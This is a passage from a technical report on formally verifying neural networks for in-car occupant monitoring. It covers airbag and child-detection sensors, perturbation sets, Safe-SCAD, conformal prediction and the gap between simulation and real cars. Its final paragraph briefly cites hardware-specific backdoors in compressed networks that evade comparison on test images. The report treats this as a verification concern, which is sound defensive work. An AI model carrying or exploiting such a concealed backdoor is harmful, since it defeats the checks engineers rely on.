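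European rules leave more to the driver. UN Regulation 16 requires cars with a front passenger airbag to carry a permanent warning label about child seats, and many models let the driver turn the airbag off with a manual switch. The regulation also requires seatbelt reminders. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers, but these don't monitor passengers.

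### Recalls of occupant sensors

Four recalls in 2026 show how existing systems fail:

| Vehicles | Number | Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda and Acura, 17 model lines | 98,892 | A capacitor in the weight sensor cracks and short-circuits | Airbag fires at a child |
| Kia EV9 | 21,290 | Faulty sensor | Airbag stays on when it should be off |
| Lexus LX | 15,264 | Too little clearance between the seat frame and a stopper | Sensor misreads the occupant |
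| Ford Bronco Sport and Maverick | More than 3,100 | A port on the sensor's bladder breaks | Airbag stays off for an adult |

Honda's seat sensor problem began when a natural disaster hit a supplier's factory. *Passenger Seat Weight Sensor Problems Cause Honda Recall* (2026) reports that another supplier then used a different circuit-board material without verifying it sufficiently. Honda had received 228 warranty claims but no US reports of crashes or injuries. Auto123's *Honda issues new recall over seat sensor problem* says 1% of the vehicles recalled in the United States, or about 1,000, are expected to have the defect. A 2024 recall for the same fault covered more than 815,000 vehicles across North America.

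Ford's fault has the opposite effect. According to *Ford Bronco Sports and Mavericks Recalled For Airbag Failures* (2026), it turns the airbag off regardless of who is in the seat. Ford knew of six broken ports and no injuries. The fault is at least visible, because the car displays a warning and the message "Passenger Airbag OFF" (Transport Canada, 2026).

*Kia recalls more than 21,000 EV9 SUVs over child airbag injury risk* (Williams, 2026) attributes the recall to a faulty sensor. *Front passenger air bag may not deploy properly/fmvss 208* (2026) attributes the Lexus problem to how the seat fits together. None of the four reported causes is a neural network that misread an image, so certifying a network on camera images would not have prevented these recalls. The recalls do show that a classifier can receive wrong measurements for years, and a proof must allow for this to cover the car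 and not just the software.

### The same network in another car

Camera networks can also be less reliable in a new cabin that looks different from the one in the training images. The seats may have another shape or fabric, the camera may sit higher, and sunlight may come through a glass roof. A network could learn to recognize an empty seat partly by its stitching and then make mistakes in a car with plain upholstery.

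Dias Da Cruz and colleagues designed SVIRO to study this problem. Its computer-generated images cover ten vehicle interiors, so researchers can train a network on images of one and test it on the others. A network's good result in the training car's cabin is weak evidence of how it will do in the others, even if the test includes new passengers.

Recordings of real cabins are harder to collect. In *In-Cabin Monitoring System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mishra, Lee and colleagues (2022) called the lack of suitable data a serious bottleneck and built their own dataset. One earlier dataset they mention uses a wide-angle depth camera and combines real and synthetic scenes. Another has 36 hours of video but only nine drivers, who can't represent the range of body sizes, clothing and postures in a large fleet.

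### What each error costs

Failing to detect a child in a hot parked car can be fatal, and the child may be unable to open the door or call for help. The second round of warnings does not help if the sensor never detected the child.

An airbag that fires at a rear-facing infant seat can also kill, because the back of the seat, and the infant's head behind it, are close to the dashboard. Turning the airbag off for an adult is dangerous too, but the belt still provides protection in a frontal crash. When the classifier's output is uncertain, turning the airbag off may therefore be the less harmful choice, especially if the car notifies the passenger. A system that did this often would leave many adults without an airbag, so the rules also require it to be on for small women.

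Frequent false alarms about forgotten children can make a detection system useless. Suppose the system raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 times that someone locks the car. A driver who locks it four times a day would get only about three false alarms every two years. But if someone leaves a child behind once in ten million lockings, there would be 10,000 false alarms for every child actually left behind, and drivers and passers-by would have good reason to assume that an alarm was false. Euro NCAP allows drivers to switch child detection off for up to 30 days at a time, so a driver annoyed by false alarms may have it switched off when a child is left in the car.

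Errors in the occupant count also differ in severity. If the car reports one person too many, rescuers may waste time searching for someone who doesn't exist, but if it reports one too few, they may stop searching while a passenger thrown from the car is still lying nearby.

### When there is no driver

In an ordinary car, the driver catches many of these mistakes. A parent knows whether an infant is in the front seat and can check the airbag light. Euro NCAP's rules depend on the driver in this way. With a manual airbag switch, the driver classifies the passenger, and an advisory system only prompts them to change the setting.

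In a driverless taxi, nobody has this role. Mishra and colleagues point out that the passengers may be strangers and that none is in charge of the vehicle. Their list of monitoring tasks therefore includes arms outside the window, harassment, weapons and damage to the car, as well as belts and child seats. The car could show a belt warning to the passenger concerned, but a small child may not understand it, and a passenger who is asleep or drunk may not respond. The car would then have to remain stationary, pull over or contact the operator.

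Some of Euro NCAP's definitions also don't fit driverless taxis. The protocol lets the car assume that the driver's seat is occupied, which would usually be wrong. It treats a journey as over when the car is switched off and the driver's door opens, but a driverless taxi may carry passengers all day without anyone opening that door. If a parent gets out and leaves a sleeping infant behind, the car has to detect the infant before driving to the next customer.

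Letting the operator's staff look through the cabin camera raises privacy concerns, so Mishra and colleagues process the images inside the vehicle. They note that blurring faces makes it harder to judge passengers' emotions and intentions. Counting people and checking seat belts should require much less personal information, so an operator could keep those functions separate and send images to its staff only when a check fails.

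## How verification could be applied to passenger monitoring

A brief search found no published robustness certificate for a network that detects or classifies passengers. A longer search might find one, and suppliers may have unpublished results. The papers found were about recognition. *Cost-based Feature Transfer for Vehicle Occupant Classification* (2015) proposes one overhead camera for all passenger seats, to control child locks and switch off airbags. *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) covers 13 real car interiors and separates people, child seats and objects from the cabin before classifying them, so that the result depends less on the upholstery. *DFKI Cabin Simulator* (2020) reports an average precision of 88.6% for a detector trained on 10,000 of SVIRO's synthetic depth images and tested on finding one person in the driver's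 seat of a real test cabin.

### Safe-SCAD and the driver who has to take over

The nearest published case concerns drivers rather than passengers. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or text until the car asks them to take over, and some drivers respond late or not at all. The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a project that built a neural network to predict this response, applied verification methods to it, and used the results to design a driver alert system. The project involved the University of Virginia, the University of York and Carnegie Mellon University.

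Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepTake*, present the predictor. It uses 21 features from the ten seconds before a takeover request:

| Source | Features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking glasses | Gaze position, pupil size, how long and in what order the eyes rest on things | 5 |
| Pulse sensor | Variation between heartbeats | 3 |
| Skin sensor | Number and height of peaks in skin conductance, a sign of stress | 2 |
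| Questionnaire | Gender, workload, stress | 3 |
| Current activity | Talking, using a phone, reading or solving problems | 1 |
| Vehicle | Speed, pedals, steering, lane position, distance to the hazard | 7 |

Separate networks predict whether the driver will take over, how long it will take, and how well the driver will steer around an obstacle. The takeover time falls into one of three classes: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, or longer. Pakdamanian and colleagues report accuracies of 96% for whether the driver will take over, 93% for the takeover time, and 83% for the quality of the steering.

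The data came from a driving simulator with a 30-inch monitor, sunny weather and no surrounding traffic. Twenty people aged 18 to 30 took part, and 17 were included in the analysis. Each of the 17 went through 45 situations, for a total of 765, in which the car gave a correct alarm, gave a false alarm or failed to warn of a hazard. The paper's "2 million observations" are sensor readings, 2,560 for each situation. If each situation counts once, the 15% set aside for testing is about 115 examples, which is few for a system meant to judge any driver.

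### What the project verified

Each DeepTake network has only 45 ReLUs, in three hidden layers. The network the project verified may have had a different layout, but it also took a list of measurements as input and gave a class of takeover behavior as output. Grese and Pasareanu explain how they analyze such a network with Marabou, the SMT solver described earlier.

An engineer can find the smallest change δ that alters the prediction for one driver's data by repeatedly narrowing the range. If Marabou proves that no change up to δ = 0.1 alters the prediction but returns a counterexample at 0.2, the next query tries 0.15. A sensitivity check does the same for a single feature while holding the others fixed, and it can treat increases and decreases separately. It might show that a slightly shorter distance to the hazard changes the prediction while a longer one does not.

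These proofs cover only small areas around individual drivers' data. To cover larger ones, Grese and Pasareanu use a method called DeepSafe:

1. Group the data into clusters that each contain a single label, such as "fast".
2. Take the center of each cluster as the point to verify.
3. Find the largest radius around the center within which Marabou can prove that the label stays the same.
4. Store the resulting "safe region", so that software in the car can check whether a new input lies inside one.

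The guidance draws on a 2021 conference paper about the project's predictor, but it doesn't give the regions' radii, how many regions there are or what share of drivers' data falls inside them. These figures matter because a region defined by many features can cover much less of a cluster than its radius suggests. If a region extends 90% of the way to the edge of a cluster in each of 21 features, it contains only 0.9²¹, or 11%, of the cluster's volume. Real data are not spread evenly, so the share of drivers inside the region might be far higher than 11%, or lower.

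Distance is also a poor measure of change for some features. A gender coded as 0 or 1 cannot change by 0.1, and the variation in a person's pulse does not change independently of their stress. A region defined by distance can therefore exclude realistic combinations of features and include impossible ones, as can a ball of pixel values around an image.

### From proofs to alerts

The project's controller uses lights, sounds and vibration to regain the driver's attention. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) describes it as a loop that monitors the driver, analyzes the data, plans an alert and issues it. The paper reports finding no earlier work on how to design such software automatically and provide enough assurance to satisfy a regulator.

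Calinescu's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* explains how the project's method, DeepDECS, connects the network and the controller. During development, verification helps measure how uncertain the network's predictions are, and conventional tools then build a controller that allows for this uncertainty. On the road, a further check rates each prediction as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and the controller acts cautiously on the untrustworthy ones.

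An example with invented figures shows why the rating helps. Suppose 80% of predictions pass the check and 98% of those are correct, while only 70% of the rest are correct. A controller that ignores the check acts on a wrong prediction in 7.6% of cases. If it alerts the driver whenever the check fails, it relies on a wrong prediction in only 1.6% of cases, but it issues an alert in at least 20%. Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that frequent alarms can startle drivers and add to their stress, so the extra alerts also carry a safety risk.

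The controller's guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the error rates matching those in the test data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS by computing a new controller when the network changes, but its case study is a robot, not a car.

Safe-SCAD shows that engineers can use verification results in a monitoring system, but it provides much less evidence that they could verify a passenger detector, whose input is an image with thousands of values.

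### Proposed specifications for the cabin

The specifications, perturbation sets and voting rules from here on are proposals that apply the published methods to passenger monitoring. The numbers in the examples are invented.

A cabin network's labels matter only because the car acts on them, so each specification should rule out the harmful action and tolerate harmless confusions:

| Decision | What the test picture shows | What must hold for every changed picture |
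|---|---|---|
| Child alarm, belt reminder | A person | A "person" label has the highest score |
| Airbag | An infant in a rear-facing seat | No label that turns the airbag on has the highest score |
| Airbag | A small woman | No label that turns the airbag off has the highest score |
| Restraint strength | An adult of known size | The output is the correct size class or a neighboring one |
| Emergency call | The whole cabin | The reported number of people is correct |
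| False alarms | An empty seat or a bag | No "person" label has the highest score |

As with pedestrian detectors, the condition on false alarms rules out a network that labels every seat "child".

A partial result can still be useful for the emergency call. Suppose the verifier proves that the network reports two of five seats as occupied and one as empty, but cannot decide the other two. The reported number of passengers must then be between two and four.

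### The same bounds, two decisions

Take a picture of a child in the front passenger seat and a network with three labels. Over some perturbation set, a verifier computes these limits on the scores:

| Label | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Adult | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Empty | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The child score is always at least 1.2 and the empty score is always at most 0.4. This proves that the network never classifies the seat as empty, with a margin of at least 0.8. If the car raises an alarm after locking whenever the network classifies a seat as not empty, the alarm is guaranteed for every picture in the set, even if the network mistakes the child for an adult.

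The bounds do not prove that the network will label the passenger "child" rather than "adult". The score for "child" could be as low as 1.2 and the score for "adult" as high as 2.2, so the bounds do not rule out an "adult" label by a margin of up to 1.0. If that label turns the airbag on and the airbag must be off for this child, the certificate cannot show that the airbag decision is safe.

The bounds do not prove that the network ever makes this mistake. If brighter light raises both scores together, the child score could still be higher in every picture. As with the small network earlier, bounding the difference between the scores directly may show whether it is.

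Engineers could also change the decision rule so that the airbag turns on only when the "adult" score exceeds the "child" score by at least 1.2. The airbag would then stay off for every picture in this set, since the difference cannot exceed 1.0. But it would also stay off for some small adults, so engineers would have to verify the new rule on pictures of small adults as well.

### Lamps, sunlight and a tilted camera

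Dias Da Cruz and colleagues write that cabin images are hard to collect, partly because of lighting, weather, seat textures, other interior features and changes in the camera's pose. Several of these factors are easier to describe mathematically than the weather.

Light from different sources adds up. If a camera photographs the same seat with its infrared lamp off and then on, the difference between the two pictures is the lamp's contribution. A third picture in sunlight gives the sun's contribution in the same way. Every mixture then follows from

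x′ = x_dark + s·x_lamp + k·x_sun,

where s is the strength of the lamp and k that of the sun. An aging or dirty lamp might correspond to values of s between 0.7 and 1. The formula has two free parameters, however many pixels the picture has.

Adding the brightness from separate light sources works only if the camera's stored values are proportional to the light, which many cameras do not ensure by default. Strong sunlight also exceeds what a camera can record. If the lamp adds 80 brightness steps at a pixel and the sun adds 200, the sum z is 280, but the camera stores 255. A verifier can include this limit exactly, because the smaller of z and 255 equals 255 − ReLU(255 − z). Where an infant's blanket and the seat behind it both reach 255, the contrast between them is lost, and a failed proof would then reflect a real weakness of the camera.

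Verifying robustness to moving shadows is harder. When the car turns a corner, the shadow of a window frame sweeps across the seat, and pixels along its edge jump between dark and bright. Only two angles are needed to describe the sun's direction, but computing the shadows requires a three-dimensional model of the cabin and the person in it.

Small camera rotations add three parameters, and the exact formula given earlier applies to them. They matter particularly if the camera sits on a mirror that drivers adjust. Shifting the camera is a bigger problem than on the road because everything in the cabin is close. With the focal length of 320 pixels used earlier, moving the camera sideways by 1 cm shifts the image of a passenger who is 80 cm away by four pixels, about 12 times as far as the pedestrian in the road example.

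Seat position is also hard to model, even though two numbers, for slide and recline, can describe it. A seat that slides 10 cm across the camera's view at a distance of 80 cm shifts by 40 pixels in the image, uncovers part of the cabin behind it and moves the passenger with it. Engineers would need pictures or a rendered model for many seat positions, plus a bound on what happens between them.

### Blankets, bags and clothing

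A plain blanket pulled up over a passenger can be described by two parameters, the height of its edge and its shade of gray. In a picture with 100 rows of pixels, the verifier can check each possible edge height separately, which leaves the shade as the only free value. A rectangular bag takes five parameters: two for position, two for size and one for shade. Neither description covers folds, patterns or soft shadows. If the blanket may have any pattern and covers 60 columns and 80 rows, it adds 4,800 free values, one for each pixel.

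Verification also cannot make up for information missing from the camera image. A child completely covered by a blanket may produce the same image as a bag under a blanket, and no network can then satisfy a specification that requires "person" for the first and "no person" for the second. Engineers have to decide how much of a body must remain visible for the camera's specification to apply, and use another sensor for the other cases.

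Posture, clothing and body size are hard to define for a different reason. No simple formula describes every picture of a passenger leaning forward in a thick coat, just as none describes every picture of the road bends that Cheng and colleagues studied. A digital human figure could provide parameters, such as joint angles, height and waist size. According to Mishra and colleagues, an earlier project used MakeHuman and Blender, programs that create human figures and render scenes, to test networks that estimate posture. But that project rendered selected postures, while a proof would also have to cover every posture between them. If a verifier divided each of 12 joint angles into ten parts, it would have to solve a trillion smaller problems, which would take about 32 years at a thousandth of a second each.

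Engineers could avoid rendering by using the method that Cheng and colleagues used for Audi. They would train an additional network to recognize "leaning forward" and then try to prove that the monitoring network never outputs "empty" when the additional network detects that posture. But as in the Audi study, the last layers may lack the necessary information, because a network that only decides whether a seat is occupied needs little detail about posture.

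### Radar needs its own sets

Radar detects movement through the timing of reflected waves, so pixel distances and formulas for light don't apply to it. If a sleeping child's chest moves by A, the distance to the chest and back changes by 2A, and the reflected wave shifts by 2A/λ cycles, where λ is the wavelength. A common type of cabin radar uses a wavelength of 5 mm, so a movement of 1 mm shifts the wave by 0.4 cycles.

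One simple model of the signal is

r(t) = B·cos(φ + (4πA/λ)·sin(2πft)),

with the strength of the reflection B, the breathing rate f and a starting phase φ that depends on the exact distance to the child. A specification could require the output "occupied" for all breathing rates between 15 and 40 per minute, all chest movements above a stated minimum, a range of reflection strengths and every starting phase. The verifier can enclose the resulting curves between straight lines, as Durand and colleagues did for pixels in a turning camera.

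At certain distances, a small movement hardly changes r(t), and these dead spots recur every 1.25 mm. A laboratory that tests a dummy in four positions could easily miss them all, but a proof over every starting phase would cover them. To address this problem, radar designers usually record a second signal, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is strong where the first is weak. Verification would check whether the network uses both signals properly.

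This model leaves out reflections from metal parts, a second person's breathing and the car rocking in the wind. A toy swinging from a headrest can also produce a signal much like a breathing chest's, so engineers cannot require the network to tell every toy from every child.

If the car raises an alarm when either the camera or the radar detects a person, a certificate for one of them is enough to guarantee the alarm. For example, the radar certificate could cover a child under a blanket, even if the camera misses the child. However, false alarms from both sensors add up.

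### From one frame to ten

A car can base an alarm on several frames. Suppose it takes ten frames after someone locks it and raises an alarm if the network reports "occupied" in at least six. If a verifier has proved that the network reports "occupied" throughout the perturbation sets around seven of the frames, the alarm is guaranteed whatever the network outputs on the other three. The disturbance can differ from frame to frame, provided that it stays within each frame's set.

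The same counting applies to false alarms. If the seat is empty and five frames are certified as "empty", at most five votes can be for "occupied", so the alarm does not sound.

Engineers can sometimes prove more when a disturbance stays constant. Suppose a camera may be tilted left or right but stays in the same position for all ten frames. The verifier certifies frames 1 to 6 for left tilts and frames 4 to 9 for right tilts. Only frames 4 to 6 are certified for both directions, but the alarm is still guaranteed because at least six frames produce an "occupied" vote whichever way the camera is tilted.

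All this assumes that the person is visible in the relevant frames. If a blanket hides a child in all ten frames, the network may output "empty" for each one, and a verifier might certify these wrong outputs as robust.

A vote over ten frames is much more reliable if the network's misses are independent. Suppose the network misses the child in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five or more in ten frames is about 0.16%, so the vote almost always works. If the network instead misses 10% of children in every frame because something covers them, and never misses the rest, the error rate per frame is still 10%, but the alarm fails for 10% of children.

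Spreading the frames over a longer period helps if the child moves. Once a certified frame shows somebody on a seat, the car could also keep the cabin marked as occupied until a door opens, since people do not leave a closed car. This would work for a child who disappears under a blanket during the drive, but not for one who is already under it when the cameras switch on.

### Where a proof looks feasible

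The cabin has advantages over the road for verification. The camera is fixed, the background is nearly constant, and the seats are always in roughly the same place. The network can classify each seat separately, which avoids the problem of bounding boxes suppressing one another. A 64 by 64 grayscale image of one seat has 4,096 values, about half as many as the input to the small YOLO network in the verification competition and far fewer than a full road image. A child alarm can also take seconds to respond rather than a fraction of a second.

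Even with a fixed camera, seat covers, child seats and luggage change the background, and a carmaker would need new proofs for each interior. Removing the background first, as *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* suggests, could let one classifier serve several car models. But if segmentation removes an infant along with the seat, the infant will be missing from the classifier's input, so a useful certificate would have to cover both segmentation and classification.

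The best property to verify first is probably that the network reports "person present" for a visible occupant under changes in lamp strength, steady sunlight and small camera rotations. About five free parameters can describe these changes, and the property still holds if the network confuses a child with an adult. Existing verifiers have handled networks of a suitable size with similar sets of input changes, but only testing would show how many cabin images they could certify.

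The airbag decision is a poorer candidate for verification. Body sizes vary continuously, so some pictures will always be close enough to the boundary between "child" and "adult" that a small change alters the output. Engineers could exclude a band of sizes from the specification, but only if crash tests showed that either airbag setting is acceptably safe within that band.

### Unequal certificates for different people

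A high certified accuracy can hide large differences between groups. If a verifier certifies 80% of 900 pictures of average-sized adults but only 50% of 100 pictures of small women, the overall figure is 77%. Test accuracy may not reveal the gap either, because a network can classify both groups equally well and still have much smaller margins for one of them.

Contrast can produce such a gap. In a pixel ball of radius 2/255, the contrast between a person and the seat can shrink by up to four brightness steps. A difference of 30 steps can therefore fall to 26, but a difference of six, for someone whose skin or clothing resembles the seat, can fall to two. In visible light, images of dark skin against dark upholstery could therefore receive fewer certificates, and so could images of pale skin against beige. Skin tones differ much less in near-infrared light, so an infrared camera should reduce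 this effect, but it would not help with clothing or with groups that are rare in the training data. Small children also occupy fewer pixels, so the network has less information about them.

Carmakers should therefore report the shares of proved, refuted and undecided pictures for each group. More counterexamples in one group indicate that the network is less robust for those people. More undecided cases may only mean that their pictures are harder to verify. In both cases, the safety case has less support for that group. Each group also needs enough pictures to estimate these shares reliably. If the verifier certifies 50 of 100 pictures of small women, the true share could plausibly be between 40% and 60%, and with 20 pictures the range would be about twice as wide.

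A dataset can leave out a whole group of drivers. Safe-SCAD's participants were all 30 or younger, even though Pakdamanian and colleagues cite research that links takeover time to age. A safe region built from their data might contain the measurements of a 70-year-old driver. The proof would then guarantee that the prediction stays the same throughout that region, without any evidence that it is accurate for that driver.

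Their network also receives the driver's gender as an input. Engineers could use a sensitivity check to prove that switching this value never changes the predicted takeover time within a region. That would rule out direct dependence on gender, but pupil size or heart rate might still carry the same information. Some of the research that Pakdamanian and colleagues cite suggests that takeover times differ between men and women. If they do, requiring the prediction not to depend on the gender input could make it less accurate.

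### Privacy limits on the test data

To compare certificates between groups, engineers need pictures of many people, labeled with age, body size and skin tone, and for child detection they need pictures of infants. These pictures are sensitive even if the people in them or their parents consent, and people who consent may differ from those who refuse. Mishra and colleagues share their cabin data only on request, which protects the people in it but makes the results harder for others to check.

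If engineers blurred the faces before verification, the certificate would apply to images with blurred faces, while the camera in the car records sharp ones. The car could apply the same blurring to every image before it reaches the network, but engineers would then have to verify the blurring as part of the system.

Depth images reveal less about a person's identity and contain no skin tone, though they still show body shape. Synthetic images of people avoid most privacy problems and can include any number of people with rare body sizes. They may also lack whatever makes real people difficult to detect, so a smaller set of real images would still be needed.

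The verifier could also run inside customers' cars and send back only the number of certificates, not the pictures. But the pictures would be unlabeled, so a network that consistently overlooked infants under sunshades would still score well.

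## From the simulator to a physical vehicle

A proof about a network stays true when engineers move the network from a simulator to a car. If no image in a stated set makes the network miss a pedestrian, that also holds for any image from the car's camera that lies in the set. The weak point is the claim that the car's images do lie in the set. The difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world is the sim-to-real gap, and it has at least four parts:

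| Gap | Example | What it can undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered and real images | Real fog glows around headlights, but rendered fog may not | The claim that the car's images lie in the verified set |
| Simulated and real dynamics | The car brakes less well on a wet road | Any proof about how the car moves |
| Verified and deployed network | The car's computer rounds the weights more coarsely | The claim that the proof applies to the network in the car |
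| Planned and actual conditions | Smoke drifts across a route planned for clear air | The claim that the set covers what the car encounters |

If a physical car's dynamics differ from the model's, a closed-loop proof can fail to hold for that car, although certificates for single images are unaffected. In the emergency-braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, the car decelerates at up to 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 25 meters to stop from 20 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it would need 40 meters, so a correct proof that the modeled car stops safely from 30 meters away would not apply there. The modeled car also decelerates at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off, much more than most cars do when coasting.

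This gap mostly doesn't affect passenger monitoring, because the network's output doesn't move the car. The other three gaps affect it as much as they affect driving.

Engineers can test for gaps between the simulator and the physical vehicle in stages: simulation, recorded images from real drives, the car's own computer, a small robot or closed track, and limited use on public roads. Each stage after the first replaces something simulated with something real, and its results can send engineers back to an earlier stage.

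### Simulation and learned camera models

A simulator provides exact labels and lets engineers repeat the same drive with only the weather changed. If the car fails in a simulated situation that a proof covers, they should stop and find out why, because the proof, the specification or the simulator must contain an error.

A closed-loop proof has to account for the images the camera could record from each position. The verifier cannot easily analyze a simulator's rendering software, so researchers train a network to imitate the camera, producing an image from the vehicle's position and a few numbers that describe the surroundings. They connect this network to the control network so the verifier can compute bounds on the steering or braking commands for a whole range of positions.

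Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the source of the aircraft-taxiing benchmark described earlier. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that resemble the originals and a discriminator is trained to tell them apart. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the originals came from the flight simulator X-Plane, and the controller receives images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The full generator was too hard to verify, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it. Their proofs therefore cover the smaller network's images, which are two steps further from a real runway than the simulator's.

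A benchmark in the verification competition applies the idea to a road. Ladner and colleagues describe a generator that takes the distance to a vehicle ahead, along with four numbers for the environment, and produces an image of the vehicle at that distance. The discriminator estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. Since both networks come from the same training process, a proof shows only that their outputs are consistent with each other, which could be true even if the image looks nothing like a car at that distance.

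*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The method groups the compressed images by the correct control action, such as turning left, and connects the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs images to the driving network. A verifier then checks whether every point in the "left turn" region leads to a left turn. This lets engineers specify "all images of a left turn" without a formula. To cover disturbances, Parameshwaran and Wang also train the autoencoder on images with changed brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur, but the original images come from a driving simulator.

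### Stochastic world models

The numbers that control a GAN's images usually have no physical meaning, so engineers can't tell from a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 how dark the road may be. The stochastic world model that Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026 uses physical quantities, such as the lighting, as its inputs. The vehicle's position determines the shapes in the image, and the physical quantities change their appearance.

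The researchers compared this model with earlier ones on simulated images kept out of training. Pixel error is the root mean square difference between the generated image and the original, and a structural similarity of 1 means the two are identical.

| Braking benchmark | Camera model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
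| Grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Color | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Color | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The researchers divided starting distances of up to 60 meters and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells for verification. With the grayscale GAN, the method proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. With the color world model, it proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. The remaining 1,825 were unresolved, nearly all because the researchers had not analyzed them yet.

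No controller could have prevented most of these crashes. Even at the benchmark's maximum braking, the car could not stop in time from about 32% of the starting states, and the method found crashes in about 35% of the cells. The proofs are more informative than the crashes, but they took a lot of computing. Those for the grayscale benchmark, which uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

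### The error of the learned camera

A pixel error of 0.118 is about 15 brightness steps if the researchers scaled the images from −1 to 1, or 30 if they scaled them from 0 to 1. Both are far more than the two steps a common pixel ball allows. The error also measures only the difference from the simulator's images. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

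As with fog, engineers could cover the error by adding a pixel ball to every generated image, but the ball would have to be large enough for the worst pixel. The figures above are averages, and errors at the edge of an object can be much larger. If the model draws a dark car one pixel too far left against a bright sky, some pixels may be wrong by 100 steps or more, and hardly any useful network would be robust at that radius.

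The pixel error may also exaggerate the problem, because an error in the sky might not affect braking. A more relevant test is to run the perception network on the original and generated images and compare its distance estimates. Akinwande and colleagues plot these estimates for their models. If the estimates differ by more than the controller can tolerate, engineers should improve the camera model before relying on the proof.

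### Recorded images from real drives

Engineers can run the verifier on recorded photographs from the planned routes and compare the share it certifies with the share for simulated images. If the share is much lower for the photographs, the simulator has probably left out something that affects the network's output, and engineers should revisit the training data or the perturbation set. They can also use the recorded data to measure the network's errors against an accurate reference, such as surveyed positions.

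A recorded drive cannot be used to test how the car would respond to its own mistakes, because the next image is the same whatever the network outputs. But it can be used to measure the network's errors on real images, and conformal prediction can turn these into a limit on the next error.

Suppose engineers choose 99 independent scenes, measure the size of the error in the network's estimate of a pedestrian's distance in each, and sort the 99 errors by size. If the next scene comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 meters, the controller can allow for an error of 1.8 meters in each estimate.

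In general, with n errors and a desired probability of 1 − α, the limit is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The method doesn't require engineers to know the network's weights or assume how the errors are distributed. But they need a lot of data to reach high probabilities. For 99.9%, they need at least 999 scenes, and with exactly 999, the limit is the largest error they observed.

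The 95% figure is an average over many possible sets of calibration scenes. With any one set of 99, the limit usually covers between 91% and 98% of future scenes. Even 95% is low for a car that passes hundreds of pedestrians a day. Engineers can get a more useful limit by recording the largest error in each of 99 complete drives. The 95th smallest of these errors has at least a 95% chance of covering every moment of the next drive.

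### A new city, camera or cabin

Conformal prediction requires the calibration scenes and the new scene to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Frames from a single drive don't meet this condition, because neighboring frames resemble each other.

An error limit that holds in one city may not hold in another. Suppose the network's error exceeds 1.8 meters in every night scene and in no daytime scene. If 5% of scenes in the first city are at night, a limit of 1.8 meters covers 95% of that city's scenes. In another city where 20% of scenes are at night, the same limit covers only 80%, although the network has not changed. A camera with a wider lens or a lower position could change the errors in every scene. New upholstery may be enough to change a passenger detector's errors.

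The remedy is to collect new calibration data, which takes less work than retraining. Engineers can also calculate separate limits for day and night, so that the limits still hold if the proportion of night driving changes. If a new limit exceeds what the controller can tolerate, they have to improve the network or make the car drive more slowly.

### Combining a proof with a check of the new environment

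Conformal prediction does not show how much of a safety proof still applies after a move. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this question in three steps:

1. Use recorded drives to estimate how often the perception system makes each error in each situation. Give each rate as a range, because the data are limited.
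2. Compute the highest probability that the vehicle violates its safety requirement if the error rates can take any values in those ranges.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates also fall within the ranges.

The result has one probability inside another, such as 98% confidence that the car has at least a 99% chance of completing a drive in the new city safely.

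An invented example shows how the 98% could change. Suppose the proof holds as long as the network misses a pedestrian in no more than 5% of images. In the new city, engineers collect 400 independent images and find eight misses. If they considered all miss rates equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is within the limit is now 99.8%. With 20 misses, the probability would be only about 45%, and the proof would offer little assurance for this city. A low figure means only that the proof may not apply there; the car may still be safe.

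Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. They report that the check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. Both tasks are much simpler than driving in traffic. The method also treats the controller and the vehicle's dynamics as known, so it doesn't detect weaker brakes. To count the errors, engineers need the vehicle's true position in the new environment.

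### The car's own computer

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's computer runs the real software while a simulator feeds it sensor data. Engineers can check at this stage whether the deployed network matches the verified one.

Manufacturers often compress networks to fit a car's computer, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 or by removing weights close to zero. Suppose compression and rounding change each score by at most e on every image in the perturbation set. The correct score could fall by e while a competing score rises by e, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2e. If the original network is certified to have a margin of at least 0.4, the compressed network is therefore still certified as long as e is below 0.2.

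The hard part is establishing e for every image. Comparing the two networks on test images is not enough, as the hardware-specific backdoors of Szász and colleagues show. Engineers can instead verify the compressed network directly if the verifier models the chip's arithmetic correctly.

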